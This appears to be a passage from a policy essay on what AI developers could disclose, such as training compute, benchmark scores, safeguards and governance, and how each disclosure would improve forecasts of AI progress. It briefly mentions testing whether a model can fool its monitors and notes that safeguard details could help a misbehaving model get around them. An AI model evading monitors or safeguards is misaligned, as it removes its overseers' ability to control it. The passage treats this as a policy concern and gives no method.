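| Safety mitigations | How the developer monitors them, and how it has tested whether a model can fool the monitors |
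| Governance | Which uses are prohibited; who has access; how the company responds to worrying behaviour |

Developers would report benchmark scores at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came first. Information about capabilities and usage bears directly on the present state of AI. For instance, a developer's answer about how long its agents work unsupervised would show whether they run for minutes or for days.

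Charnock and colleagues take several objections to disclosure seriously. Figures on computing could reveal a company's strategy, including a new pretraining run long before the model's release. Descriptions of how a company uses its models could give rivals ideas. News that one developer had moved much of its computing to internal research could push others to do the same, which would speed up the race. Details of safeguards could help an attacker or a misbehaving model get around them. If a company published a score for a far stronger unreleased model, thieves would know which company to target.

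Their main reply is to give the public summaries and send the more sensitive details to regulators, or to outside experts who sign confidentiality agreements. They also suggest delaying the release of some facts and publishing computing figures only in relative terms. They point out that Anthropic already tracks the growth of its training compute this way, and that it published detailed results for Mythos Preview before any general release.

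Private reporting works well against concerns about rivals, commercial secrecy and racing, because competitors never see the figures. It helps less with theft, since a regulator's files can be stolen too. It also does not protect a company from regulators who dislike what they read, though Charnock and colleagues think companies benefit from finding such problems early.

Confidential reporting to the government gives only officials a better estimate to forecast from. Statistical agencies deal with this by collecting confidential returns from businesses and publishing totals, but that works poorly with so few developers. If three companies reported their compute and the government published the sum, each could subtract its own figure and learn the total of the other two.

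### Which disclosure would help most

Cunningham and colleagues want developers to disclose the training compute of their models since 2024. This would probably narrow the estimate more than any other disclosure, provided that it includes unreleased models. It would also greatly improve the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that a gain of 15 index points in a year takes about a tenfold increase in effective compute. If training compute grew fivefold, as the long-run trend suggests, methods improved twofold. If it grew 1.6-fold, as Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5 imply, methods improved about sixfold. Outsiders currently have to guess between these two cases.

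Ratios would be enough to estimate growth in training compute. A developer could say that one model took three times as much compute as its predecessor without revealing how much either one used. It could also wait six months before reporting, because a growth rate over several years hardly depends on the latest few months. That would address much of the objection about revealing a new training run.

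Regular scores for each developer's best internal model would come next. In the worked estimate for December 2026, the background had a typical error of 3 index points. Suppose an outside evaluator tested the best models with an error of 2 points, and unpredictable progress adds a variance of 1 each month, as before. Scores a month old would reduce the error of the estimate to 1.8 points, and scores six months old would reduce it to 2.2. The older scores would therefore give about two thirds of the improvement that the newer ones would. Similarly, in Casey and Cucurull's experiments with weather data, late observations did far less harm than missing ones.

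The reporting schedule matters as much as the scores. If developers had to report on fixed dates, they could no longer publish only when the results suited them, which would reduce the bias from selective disclosure. For someone who only wants to extend the trend in scores, scores reported on fixed dates would be more useful than the compute figures.

A good measurement of how much AI speeds up research would matter more than either for forecasts several years ahead, because it would help show whether AI progress will speed up further progress. But companies have not made this measurement, so they cannot disclose it. Until someone runs a suitable trial, the best substitutes are the share of research computing that goes to AI agents and how long those agents work unsupervised. Both are indirect, since agents can use a lot of computing on work of little value.

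Information about safeguards and governance would change the estimate least. Officials need it to judge how dangerous an internal model is, but it is weak evidence of how capable the model is or how soon the next one will arrive.
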